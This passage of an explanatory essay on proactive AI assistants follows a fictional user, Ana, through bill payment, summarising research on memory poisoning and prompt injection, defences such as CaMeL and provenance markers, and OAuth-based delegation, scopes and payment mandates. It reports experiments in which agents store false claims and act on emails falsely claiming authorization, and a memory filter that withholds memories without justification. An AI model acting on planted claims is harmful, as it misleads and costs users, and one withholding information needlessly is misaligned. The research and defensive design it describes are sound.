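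Tymshare's engineers could change the compiler so that it used the right authority for each file, but developers cannot fix a language model in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever someone types into a web form strictly as data. A language model has no such internal boundary between data and instructions, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore advises designers to assume that some confusion will remain and to limit the harm it can cause.

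### Memories that outlast their source

Ana may notice a false payment when she next looks at her account. A false memory is harder to notice, because it may have no effect until a later task makes it relevant.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenClaw agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. During a background check, an agent read a misleading post on a simulated social network. One such post recommended a version of a program with a known security flaw. It contained only a false claim and apparent endorsements from other members, with no instructions to the agent. After the agent did some unrelated tasks, the user asked it to save its notes. The researchers then opened a new session and asked for advice on the post's subject.

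When the user only hinted that the agent might write something down, it stored the false claim in 26.7% of cases and gave bad advice in 17.8%. When the user explicitly asked it to review the session and save useful findings, it stored the claim in 91.1% of cases and gave bad advice in 75.6%. Access to web search reduced the rate of bad advice from 75.6% to 42.2%, which is still high given that a search could often have exposed the false claims. Once stored, a claim could reappear without its source, as if it were the agent's own knowledge.

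When nobody asked the agent to save anything, it stored nothing false. This offers limited reassurance because OpenClaw can also be set up to save notes automatically before it condenses a long session. The experiments used a small model and a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A later fix removes uneventful background checks from the session record, but the agent still reads outside material in the same session where it talks to the user.

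How long such a memory stays dangerous depends on the memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one piece of text and tracked it through up to 60 tasks in five systems. Its influence on later tasks generally faded. When the memory already held about fifty ordinary conversations, the text affected at most 5.32% of later tasks, but in one system it still achieved the attacker's aim at least once in 45.16% of runs.

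Yang and colleagues also found that planted text spread within memory. An agent that acts on a false memory may store a record of what it did, and that record remains after the original entry is deleted. For Ana, one payment to the fraudster would enter the payment history and make the next false bill look normal.

### Marking where information came from

One defence is to label each piece of context with its source, so the agent can treat Ana's words differently from a stranger's. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this on six models by putting markers around outside documents and telling the model not to form memories from anything inside them. Without the markers, documents designed to plant false beliefs about the user succeeded between 64.2% and 99.8% of the time. With them, the rate fell below 5% for four of the models, but was still 69.6%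 for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The markers are only text in the prompt, so they depend on the model following them.

When the rule works, it also stops the agent from learning things Ana would want it to know. If her flatmate writes that she is taking over the electricity bill, an agent that remembers nothing from incoming mail will keep paying it.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much memory defences hinder an agent when nobody is attacking. A source check that blocked everything not written by the user did not hinder the agent, but only because the test treated every message as the user's own. The same check would discard most of what a proactive agent reads, because most of it comes from other people.

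Bhowmik tested another defence, in which a model judged each memory as the agent retrieved it. The model withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a blind audit found only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. Accuracy did not measurably fall. The questions were about past conversations, though, and a missing memory may matter more when an agent is about to spend money.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

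A stricter defence is to fix the agent's steps before it reads anything from outside. In CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, the model turns the user's request into a program. A separate interpreter then runs it and tracks where every value came from. An email can therefore supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step to the program.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several such defences on 15 openly available models, most of them small. Attacks succeeded in 16.66% of cases without a defence and in 0.14% with CaMeL. But when there was no attack, the agents completed 24.9% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without it. One reason is that small models often wrote programs that would not run, so stronger models should lose less, though they may still lose some. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective defence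 overall but reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of five models. *SPIDES* (2026), a related defence for agents that use a web browser, roughly doubled the cost of running them, to an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task on recent models.

CapLite, the system that Xu and colleagues built, permits a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. This protection depends entirely on a user's request, which a proactive agent lacks. Ana could instead write a standing instruction that names the electricity company's account and a maximum amount. The agent would then be safe within those limits, but it could do only what she had foreseen, which is close to ordinary automation by Tang and colleagues' definition.

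Separating instructions from data also does little about the false bill, which need not contain any instruction to the agent, because the false amount and account number are data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause contained a false claim that the user had given authorization. Two widely used injection detectors could not tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is what guessing would score.

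They also tested a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injected instructions. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can solve this problem. An agent that ignores every claim of approval in an email will leave legitimate work undone, and one that accepts them all can be fooled by an attacker who makes the claim. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent has no other way to check a claim, though often it does. Ana's assistant could compare the account number with last year's bills or look in her customer account on the electricity company's website. But such checks take time, and a genuine change of bank details will look just like a fraudulent one until somebody confirms it.

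### Barring untrusted material from starting a task

The third defence limits what the model can do if a message misleads it. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger cannot pay from Ana's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email can summarize the bill but cannot pay it.

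Zhou and Zhang (2026) give a more flexible version in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do. They hold that information can influence a decision without granting any authority. The agent could take the due date from the bill, but the permission to pay and the recipient's account would have to come from Ana.

The strict rule removes much of a proactive agent's value, because users mostly learn from outside sources about events that call for quick action. If an airline cancels Ana's flight at three in the morning, she would like the agent to book the last seat on the next one, but under this rule it can only leave her a message. She could exempt the airline and other senders she trusts, but the agent would then need a reliable way to verify senders, and an attacker who took over a trusted account would inherit the exemption. The restriction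 also has to apply to information from outside messages that the agent saves to memory. Otherwise the agent could save details from the false bill on Wednesday and on Thursday treat them as something it knows about Ana's finances.

Even a rule that works perfectly would not have prevented Wang and colleagues' results, because their steered agents took no consequential action. The agents made proposals, and the simulated users made the final choice. An agent that may not pay a stranger's bill will ask Ana whether to pay it, and the fraudster will have influenced how it asks.

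## Giving the agent an identity separate from the user's

Suppose the next electricity bill is genuine, and the assistant correctly decides to pay it at three in the morning. The easiest way to pay is to log in to Ana's bank with her user name and password, as dots can do on websites whose login details the user has stored. The bank then has no way of knowing that a program is using her account.

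### What goes wrong with a borrowed login

If the assistant logs in as Ana, the bank can't apply different rules to it. Ana might want it to pay familiar companies but never to raise her overdraft, and the bank might want to hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient for a day. Separate rules can protect the user as well as the service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical medical case in which a physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The agent can process only text, but the portal treats it as able to do whatever a physician can and gives it records that include a specialist's video assessment. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had had information about the agent's limits, it could have requested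 that a person watch the video.

The bank's records will also show that Ana made the payment. Services often log an agent's actions exactly as they would log the user's own, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the log won't show whether Ana, her assistant or a thief made it.

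Finally, Ana can't cut off only the assistant, because changing her password also locks out every other device and program that uses it.

All this applies to request-driven assistants too, but it is worse when no user session prompted the action. If Ana asks for a payment on Tuesday evening, the log will record the wrong actor, but she will probably remember asking for a payment that evening. If the assistant starts a payment on its own at three in the morning, she will have no memory of it. She will truthfully deny making it, but the bank's records will show that her correct password was used.

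The bank's fraud checks also become less reliable. A night-time login from an unfamiliar computer is a typical sign of a stolen password. If the bank blocks such logins, the assistant can't work at night. If the bank allows them for Ana, it may also allow a thief's.

### What the bank should be able to verify

South and colleagues want any third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions needed for the specific actions. A password borrowed from the user doesn't establish any of these facts.

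An agent could simply announce itself, for instance in the short text with which a browser identifies itself to a website. South and colleagues consider this insufficient, since the website can't verify it. They propose three linked tokens instead:

- A user token represents Ana, just as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which Ana signs digitally, refers to the other two and states what the assistant may do and until when.

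A service that trusts Ana's login provider can check all three. The company behind the assistant could register it with the login provider in the background when Ana sets it up. But she might still have to authorize it separately at each service, much as people do when setting up a new email program.

### Token exchange, step by step

The proposal extends OAuth, a framework that lets one program use an account at another service without the account's password. An app that requests permission to read a user's calendar is probably using OAuth. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, adds a procedure for exchanging existing tokens for a new one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693.

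Ana's assistant would deal with two parts of the bank, an authorization server that issues tokens and a payment service that accepts them:

1. The assistant obtains one token that represents Ana and another that represents itself. The standard doesn't specify how. Ana's token might come from an earlier login at which she agreed to let the assistant act for her.
2. The assistant sends both to the authorization server, Ana's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also names the service where it wants to use the new token, and the scope, meaning the permissions it wants.
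3. The server checks that both tokens are valid. Ana's may contain a `may_act` field naming a party that is allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the assistant's token.
4. The server decides, under the bank's own rules, whether to issue a new token and whether that token will name both parties. If it grants a different scope from the one requested, it has to say so in its reply.
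5. The assistant presents the new token to the payment service, which reads it and accepts or refuses the payment.

The bank should also make the assistant authenticate itself when it sends the request in step 2. Otherwise, someone who stole one token could trade it for others.

For Ana's bill, the contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
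  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "anas-assistant" },
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "exp": 1796180700
}
```

The first two fields give the issuer and the service that should accept the token. The `sub` field, short for subject, identifies the person whose account is involved, and the `act` field, short for actor, identifies whoever is acting for that person. The last field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 3:05 a.m. on 2 December 2026. The bill's amount and recipient don't appear, because the scope in this example covers payments in general.

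If the assistant sends only Ana's token in step 2, delegation is impossible, because the server has no actor to name. It can then issue only an impersonation token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "exp": 1796180700
}
```

Both tokens give the assistant the same power over Ana's money, but with the second, an impersonation token, the payment service cannot distinguish the assistant from Ana. This token is still much safer than a borrowed password, because the bank can limit the token to certain permissions, a short period or a single use.

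| What the assistant uses | Can the bank apply special rules to agents? | Whom does the payment log name? | Can Ana cut off the assistant alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's password | No | Ana | No |
| Impersonation token | Only when it issues the token | Ana | Only if the bank recorded which program received the token |
| Delegation token | Yes, at every payment | Ana and the assistant | Yes |

The last row depends on the bank. Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether a token names both parties, so an assistant that properly identifies itself may still get a token that names only Ana.

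A delegation token can also be stolen. The standard's examples include bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If a thief copied Ana's token and used it before it expired, the thief's actions would be logged as her assistant's. For bank transfers and other risky actions, the OpenID Foundation has a stricter set of rules called FAPI, which requires tokens that work only for a sender who can prove they hold a particular cryptographic key.

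### Agents that use websites like a person

None of this applies if the assistant opens the bank's website in a browser and clicks through it as Ana would. South's OpenID paper calls this impersonation at the presentation layer. The agent bypasses the interfaces where programs normally present tokens, and the service can hardly distinguish the agent's clicks from Ana's.

Under a proposal called Web Bot Auth, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, so the site can verify which company's platform the request came from. The bank could tell from the signature that it was dealing with an AI agent from a known company, which is the first of the three things on South and colleagues' list. It could not tell whether the agent was acting for Ana or what she had allowed.

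Some services would rather not know whether a user is an agent, or would block any agent that identified itself, so some agents have a reason to stay hidden. Courts have begun to deal with the resulting disputes.

### Model, process, agent and provider

The `act` field in the example holds one name, "anas-assistant", but a bank might want to know about four different things behind it.

| Identity | In Ana's case | What the bank could do with it |
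|---|---|---|
| Model | A particular version of a language model, which many assistants share | Set stricter limits if that version has a known flaw |
| Running process | The program that is working for Ana on some server tonight | Check that the request comes from the program that holds the right key |
| Agent | Ana's assistant, which stays the same when the process restarts or the model changes | Apply Ana's permissions, and cut off this assistant alone |
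| Provider | The company that operates the assistant | Contact or block the company if many of its agents misbehave |

In the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and four other companies treat an agent as a workload, the technical term for a running program. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and credentials cryptographically bound to it, so that the agent can prove the identifier is its own. It advises against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs, because they don't convey an identity and anyone who copies them can use them. It also forbids exposing any credentials to the language model itself.

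A workload identity establishes which program is running. South's OpenID paper argues that a service also needs some idea of how the program will behave, and suggests adding the model, its version and the provider to the identity. This would help Ana's bank, because if the provider replaced the model overnight, the assistant would keep its name and permissions but might begin to make different mistakes.

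Workload identities work best within one company, which can inspect its own servers before it vouches for a program on them. Ana's bank can't inspect the provider's servers, so it has to rely on the provider's statement about what is running there.

In practice, according to the same paper, services often identify an agent only by a client ID, a label that an application receives when it registers with a service. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to outside tools, applications have been able to register automatically. This is convenient, but it creates large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable developer or company.

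### When one agent passes a task to another

Ana's assistant might not pay the bill itself. Suppose it passes the task to another company's billing agent, which compares the amount with her meter readings and then pays. Token exchange can record this by nesting one actor inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "anas-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "payments:send"
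}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so this token shows that the billing agent is acting for Ana and got the task from her assistant. But when deciding whether to accept the payment, the payment service is allowed to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". The bank can use the nested entries to reconstruct what happened, but the standard doesn't allow it to refuse the payment on the grounds that the task passed through an agent it distrusts.

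The scope therefore has to include whatever limits Ana set. If her assistant may pay up to €100, the billing agent should be able to pay no more than that, and preferably only this bill. The standard lets the authorization server issue a narrower token at each step but doesn't require it to.

South's OpenID paper compares two ways of narrowing permissions. With token exchange, each agent asks a central server for a more limited token, which gives the bank control over every step but takes time. With token formats such as macaroons, any holder of a token can add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but can't remove existing ones. These tokens resemble the capabilities that Hardy recommended after the Tymshare incident, because holding one gives an agent the right to act. Their main weakness is that they are hard to revoke, since the issuer may not know who holds the later versions.

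Cryptography can guarantee that each agent in the chain gets no more permissions than the one before it, but not that it gets the right ones. Zhou and Zhang note that the choice of scope may depend on a language model. They also point out that permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. For example, Ana let her assistant read her bills, but she didn't thereby allow it to send them to another company. And if the flatmate writes that she has already paid, the assistant may change its plan while the billing agent carries on with the old one.

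South and colleagues suggest that the second agent should first restate the limits precisely, for example as read-only access to two columns of a particular table. The user or the first agent then approves this version, and the system logs it. This would catch many misunderstandings during the day. At three in the morning, however, only the assistant is available to approve the restatement, and if it has misunderstood Ana, it could approve one with the same mistake.

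### Which of these are standards

Although Jones and colleagues' document is only a "Proposed Standard", it has been through public review, represents the consensus of the IETF community, and has been approved by the IETF's steering group. It wasn't written for AI agents, though, and much of the later work is meant to fill the gaps.

In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) focus on getting the user's consent. When a service refuses an agent's request, the application sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the agent's name. Once the user logs in and agrees, the server issues a temporary code. The application submits this code with the agent's own token, and the server checks that the agent is the one the user approved. The server then issues an access token that identifies the user, the application and the agent.

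Senarath and Dissanayaka rightly criticize RFC 8693 for not explaining how to obtain the token that represents the user, and their procedure fills that gap. Their complaint that RFC 8693 is mainly for communication between servers or for impersonation is less fair, since they take the `act` field from it.

Their draft and the OpenID paper agree on the main point, that a token should name both the user and the agent, and the paper cites the draft as an example. The paper surveys problems and possible solutions, while the draft specifies one procedure in enough detail for a programmer to build it. The paper also covers chains of agents and agents that work for several people at once. It concludes that existing methods work well when the user is present and everything happens within one organization, but may fall short when an agent works independently or across organizations.

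The draft's main weakness shows when an agent starts tasks on its own. If the bank refuses the assistant's request at three in the morning, the procedure opens a login page while Ana is asleep. She would have to consent beforehand, but the token in the draft's example lasts only an hour. Jones and colleagues do provide for the user's absence by letting a server issue a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens after the user has left.

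The draft is also meant to ensure explicit consent, but it specifies only that the server "MAY" display a consent screen, which in IETF documents means the screen is optional.

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed. Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a working group may discuss a proposal without accepting it as a standard. Two more recent drafts cover other gaps. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, or to show whether an actor is a person, an agent or another program. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), another individual draft, combines evidence of consent with delegation through several agents.

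| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693) | Approved IETF standard |
| South and colleagues | Research proposal |
| South's OpenID paper | Recommendations, not a specification |
| Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual draft, expired on 26 February 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by an IETF working group and continued under a new name, but still a draft |
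| McGuinness | Individual draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* | Individual draft of July 2026 |

Kasselman and colleagues' draft is the furthest along, though it mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Some people worked on several of these documents (Dissanayaka and Lombardo, for instance, both contributed to the OpenID paper), so the agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it may seem.

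### Tracking people through their agents

Several groups at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco discussed how to identify agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify them and what doing so means for the people they act for.

An agent's identifier can also identify its user. If Ana's assistant uses the same name at her bank, her pharmacy and a dating site, those three could combine their records and learn things about her that none of them knew alone. A proactive agent creates more records than Ana would, because it also checks prices and appointments while she is doing something else. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that each agent has exactly one stable identifier helps with audits, but it makes this matching easier.

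The login provider may see even more than the services do. Because it handles every login, it can follow an agent from service to service and build a detailed profile of the user. South and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal has this weakness.

One reply is to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service. The bank and the pharmacy then can't match their records by the agent's name, although they might still match them by Ana's email address or card number. The login provider can connect the pseudonyms because it issued them.

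Verifiable credentials are digitally signed statements that an agent can carry and present without involving the login provider each time. With suitable cryptography, an agent could prove that it has permission to do something without revealing whose agent it is. South's OpenID paper describes this approach as promising but hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations. The anonymity also suits some services much better than others. For example, a shop may only need to know that the customer is over 18, but a bank has to know whose money it is moving.

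The objection is also weaker where Ana already has an account. Her bank knows who she is whether the assistant uses her password or its own name. With a separate identity, the bank mainly learns that she uses an assistant, and perhaps which one. Ana would lose the most privacy on sites she would otherwise visit anonymously, such as a newspaper or a page about a medical condition. Those sites rarely need to know whose agent is visiting. A signature that identifies only the provider, as in Web Bot Auth, would let them block a badly behaved provider without learning which of its customers the agent is working for.

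That compromise might not last. South's OpenID paper foresees a two-tier web where identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions. If sites began to ask for the user's identity as well as the provider's, people who wanted to stay anonymous might have to do without an assistant.

### What a valid token leaves open

A valid token proves that someone granted authority, but not that the user wanted this particular action. The fraudster's bill from the previous week would therefore have led to the same kind of token as the genuine one. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares the identity systems now under development to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

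South and colleagues' delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, which the bank could compare with the payment. This would help if Ana had stated the goal, but a proactive agent would have to write the summary itself, and a false bill would make the summary wrong as well as the payment.

Kasselman and colleagues face the same difficulty. In their model, an agent receives a "mission" from a user, a system or another agent, and a planning step turns it into specific permissions. They leave the details of that step out of their draft. But nobody gave Ana's assistant a mission that night. It had only whatever she had agreed to earlier. If she allowed it to make "payments" in March, that permission would be enough to get a valid token for either bill in December.

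## Permission given in advance for actions not yet known

When Ana agreed to "payments" in March, she probably had her rent and her phone bill in mind, not a fraudster's bill eight months later. Every standing permission has this problem, because the user has to agree before anyone knows which action the agent will take.

Someone who approves a single payment can look at that payment, but someone who gives a standing permission can only look at a description of what it allows. The actions that fit the description will include some that nobody thought of. If the description is narrow, the agent will often have to stop and ask, while a broad one will sometimes let it do things that the person would have refused.

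### Permission to watch and permission to act

It takes very little effort to connect a mailbox to an assistant, but the assistant can then do several quite different things with the mail. Ferreira argues that an agent must know what it may perceive, remember, infer, learn from and do. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, a proposal for assistants that support one person over many years, divide consent in a similar way, into what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. Even an electricity bill shows how far apart these permissions can be:

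| Permission | What the agent might do with Ana's electricity bill |
|---|---|
| Observe | Read the bill when it arrives |
| Remember | Keep a record of how much electricity she uses each month |
| Infer | Conclude from a very low figure for August that nobody was at home |
| Share | Send her usage record to a price-comparison site |
| Act | Move her to a cheaper supplier |

Each step adds a risk, so Ana might happily accept the first two and refuse the rest. A record of when her flat is empty would interest a burglar much more than a single bill would, and a change of supplier leaves her with a contract she didn't choose. Because each step builds on earlier ones, her agreement to the first can be mistaken for agreement to all of them.

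Inferences are especially hard to foresee. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) describes a user who knowingly shares sleep data without expecting the system to infer a health condition from it. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an assistant schedules pet-care deliveries, and someone uses this harmless information to work out that the home is empty. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) distinguishes memory, which consists of pieces of what the user said earlier, from inference, which produces conclusions the user never stated. Ana can look through what she has told the assistant, but she can't list in advance everything it might conclude. It may be more practical for her to rule out conclusions about whole subjects, such as her health.

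Permission to act differs from the other permissions because it lets the agent change something outside itself, sometimes permanently. Tang and colleagues recommend separate permissions for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to other people, and irreversible commitments. Ana could then let the assistant draft any reply and move entries in her calendar, but send messages and make payments herself.

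### Why "send mail" is too coarse

An OAuth scope is usually just a short label. Suppose Ana grants the scope "send mail" so the assistant can confirm an appointment with her dentist. The label doesn't include the dentist or the appointment, so the assistant could use the same token to send her employer a resignation letter.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes the limits of OAuth scopes. A user can only grant or refuse a scope, and cannot use it to limit an agent to 100 downloads an hour, for example. A scope also states what an agent may do, but not when. In one example, a user wants his home hub to turn on the bedroom lights, set the thermostat and start the coffee maker at seven on weekdays. OAuth can give the hub lasting access to each device, but developers have to build the seven o'clock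 condition separately, and different manufacturers may do so in incompatible ways.

Finer permission scopes help only up to a point, because a home with hundreds of devices could need thousands of scopes, and few people would read a consent screen that listed them all.

Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension of OAuth, replaces the label with a structured description, such as a payment of $50 to a particular recipient. This is precise enough, but the agent has to know the amount and the recipient when it asks. In December, Ana's assistant doesn't know what the March bill will be. Chen and colleagues suggest "bounded capabilities" as a possible solution. The user approves a set of limits, such as $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles, and the authorization server checks each specific request against them. Their draft doesn't specify a protocol for this because it is meant only to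 describe what is missing.

### One rule and three bills

Ana could replace "payments" with a rule of this kind:

- **Payee:** her electricity company, at the account number she has confirmed
- **Maximum:** €120 per payment
- **Frequency:** one payment per calendar month
- **Expiry:** 30 June
- **Ask first if:** the account number has changed, the bill is more than 25% higher than the last one, or the payment would leave less than €300 in her account

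From January to June, the agent can spend at most 6 × €120 = €720 under this rule, all of it with a company Ana already deals with. Under the old permission, it could have emptied her account. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on the company ChainIT's own system for authorizing payments, lists similar limits for agents. It adds a cap on total spending and requires a person's approval for a new payee or a higher amount.

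Suppose the next three bills look like this:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €88 | €96 | €91 |
| Account number | Confirmed | New | Confirmed |
| What the agent may do | Pay | Ask | Pay |
| Does Ana want to pay? | Yes | Only if the new number is genuine | No |

The agent pays the January bill and saves Ana a minute. The February bill includes a notice that the company has changed banks, which may be true or another fraud. The agent doesn't need to know which, because the money stays in Ana's account until she confirms the new account number.

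On the day the March bill arrives, Ana phones the company to dispute the meter reading, and the company tells her to wait for a corrected bill. She doesn't write any of this down. The bill meets every condition Ana set, so the agent acts within her terms when it pays the bill overnight.

Ana could add a condition about disputes, but she would have to think of it before the dispute arose, and the agent would have to find out about the phone call. A rule works only for circumstances that its author foresaw and the agent can observe. The limits at least keep any unwanted payment small. They also allow the agent to pay without requiring it to, so it must still estimate how likely Ana is to want each bill paid. But with no record of the phone call, it would also think she was likely to want the March bill paid.

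A tight rule leaves the assistant little to decide, but less predictable events need a looser one. If Ana wants the assistant to get her home after a cancelled flight, she can't name the payee in advance. She might instead let it spend up to €300 on any seat that gets her home the same day. This permission covers the emergency she has in mind, but it also lets the assistant spend €290 when the airline would have put her on a free flight an hour later.

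Limits can also fail when several requests or agents draw on the same budget. Blackburn and colleagues point out that two simultaneous requests can be checked against the same balance and together exceed a limit that neither exceeds alone. If Ana's assistant and a second billing agent both checked at the same moment whether anyone had paid in March, both might pay. ChainIT's system therefore reserves the money before it authorizes a payment. Chen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user allows 100 units for a whole trip and a flight agent and a hotel agent at separate companies share the budget. Each agent can stay within the limit while the two together overspend, and no standard yet lets the companies keep a common running total.

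### Recording what the user agreed to

Ana's rule has to be stored somewhere that the agent's guesses can't change it, which is the purpose of the permission ledger in Tang and colleagues' model. Her entry would name her current account, the electricity for her flat, one capped payment a month, and 30 June. The ledger changes according to this formula:

*κ*ₜ₊₁ = *K*(*κ*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *f*ₜᵖᵉʳᵐ)

Here *κ*ₜ is the current ledger, *a*ₜ is the agent's latest action, *f*ₜᵖᵉʳᵐ is the part of the user's feedback that the system has verified as a decision about permission, and *K* is the procedure that produces the new ledger. If Ana remarks that the agent could do this every month, her remark doesn't change the ledger until the system has verified it as consent.

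Tang and colleagues don't specify how *K* works. If a language model decided which sentences counted as consent, an email that falsely claimed Ana's approval might get into the ledger. This is a realistic danger, given how often the model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment acted on such claims. It would be safer to accept changes only through a channel that outsiders can't write to, such as a settings page behind Ana's login.

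When the ledger doesn't cover an action, the agent can still ask for permission just in time. Chen and colleagues call the main difficulty with such requests "context collapse". In their example, Alice asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday afternoon, she sees a consent screen for letting it book parks and write to her calendar. The picnic, the choice of park and the fee aren't on the screen, so she may be puzzled or take it for phishing. They want each request to include its reason. The reason is even more necessary when the agent is proactive, because the user may have no earlier instruction to remember.

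### From a sentence to a rule

Few people would write Ana's rule in the form above. She would more likely tell the assistant to pay the electricity bill if it looks normal, and someone or something would then have to translate "normal" into the figures €120 and 25%.

Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, another individual draft submitted to the IETF, propose a procedure for this. In their example, a user asks an assistant to add something cheap to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November, during a sale. The agent turns the request into a rule in Rego, a language for policies that software can check:

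```
allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }
```

The agent sends the rule to the shop's authorization server, which shows the user a plain-language request to let the agent add items under $50 to the cart until 23:59. If the user agrees, the server registers the rule and issues a token that refers to it. The token also contains a signed record of the words on the screen, the user's click and the time. The shop then checks the agent's actions against the rule. A separate audit trail records how the system interpreted vague words, such as "cheap" as $50.

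These records are the draft's most useful feature, because they would help to show whether a mistake came from a vague request, a misreading by the agent or a misleading screen. But in the draft's example, the text the user reads doesn't match the rule the shop enforces. The text mentions only the cart, while the rule checks only the amount, so it would also allow a purchase, or ten separate transactions of $50. The draft also suggests reading "night" as midnight to six in the morning, although the token in the example is valid from mid-morning until 23:59. These are slips in an illustration, and the draft expired on 31 August 2026, but they show how easily a rule can differ from the consent it is supposed to represent.

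People can also misunderstand a rule that the software carries out correctly. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni, 2026) describes a pilot with 20 adults about an assistant that remembers a user buying a desk for a temporary workspace. Participants chose whether the assistant could use that memory for no recommendations, only for the same task, or for any task. They then saw one use that their rule allowed and one that it blocked. Finally, they predicted whether the assistant could use the memory to recommend a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment.

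Ten of the 20 participants were wrong or unsure about at least one prediction. None of those ten said the results matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten. The mistakes went in both directions, so people weren't simply too trusting. The participants were friends and classmates of the researchers, and half of them finished in 41 seconds or less, so the exact proportion means little.

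The preview was part of the problem. Every possible rule would have blocked its blocked example, so people learned nothing from it about their own choice. Tonni calculates that 36 of the 39 possible previews have this defect for a typical rule about a single purchase. A better preview for Ana would show a case where plausible rules differ, such as an ordinary bill with a new account number. Nobody has yet tested whether such previews help.

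Tonni also cites an experiment by Yan in which rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than a review of each action, because most of the rules were just instructions to ask. A tool for writing rules may therefore be of little help to people who can't decide beforehand what the rules should be.

### Purchases while the user is away

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which applies advance permission to shopping. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorized. Users who are present for a purchase sign a cart mandate for the exact items and price, while those who will be absent sign an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. Once those conditions are met, the agent produces the cart mandate itself. Google's example was an agent that buys concert tickets as soon as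 they go on sale. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

When the user is absent, they have signed only the conditions for a purchase, not the purchase itself. The seller can verify that the signature is genuine and that the order meets the conditions, which is far more than a token for "payments" would show. But if Ana signs for one ticket at up to €80, and a friend gives her a ticket the evening before the sale, the agent will still buy another under a valid mandate, just as it paid the disputed March bill under a valid rule.

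An intent mandate also starts from a wish the user has stated. This works for the concert, but not for the internet bill in OpenAI's advertising, where a dot notices on its own that the bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. To sign a new contract while its user was away, the dot would need a mandate broad enough to cover opportunities nobody had named. Otherwise, it would have to propose a specific mandate and wait for the user to sign it.

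### Should habits count as permission?

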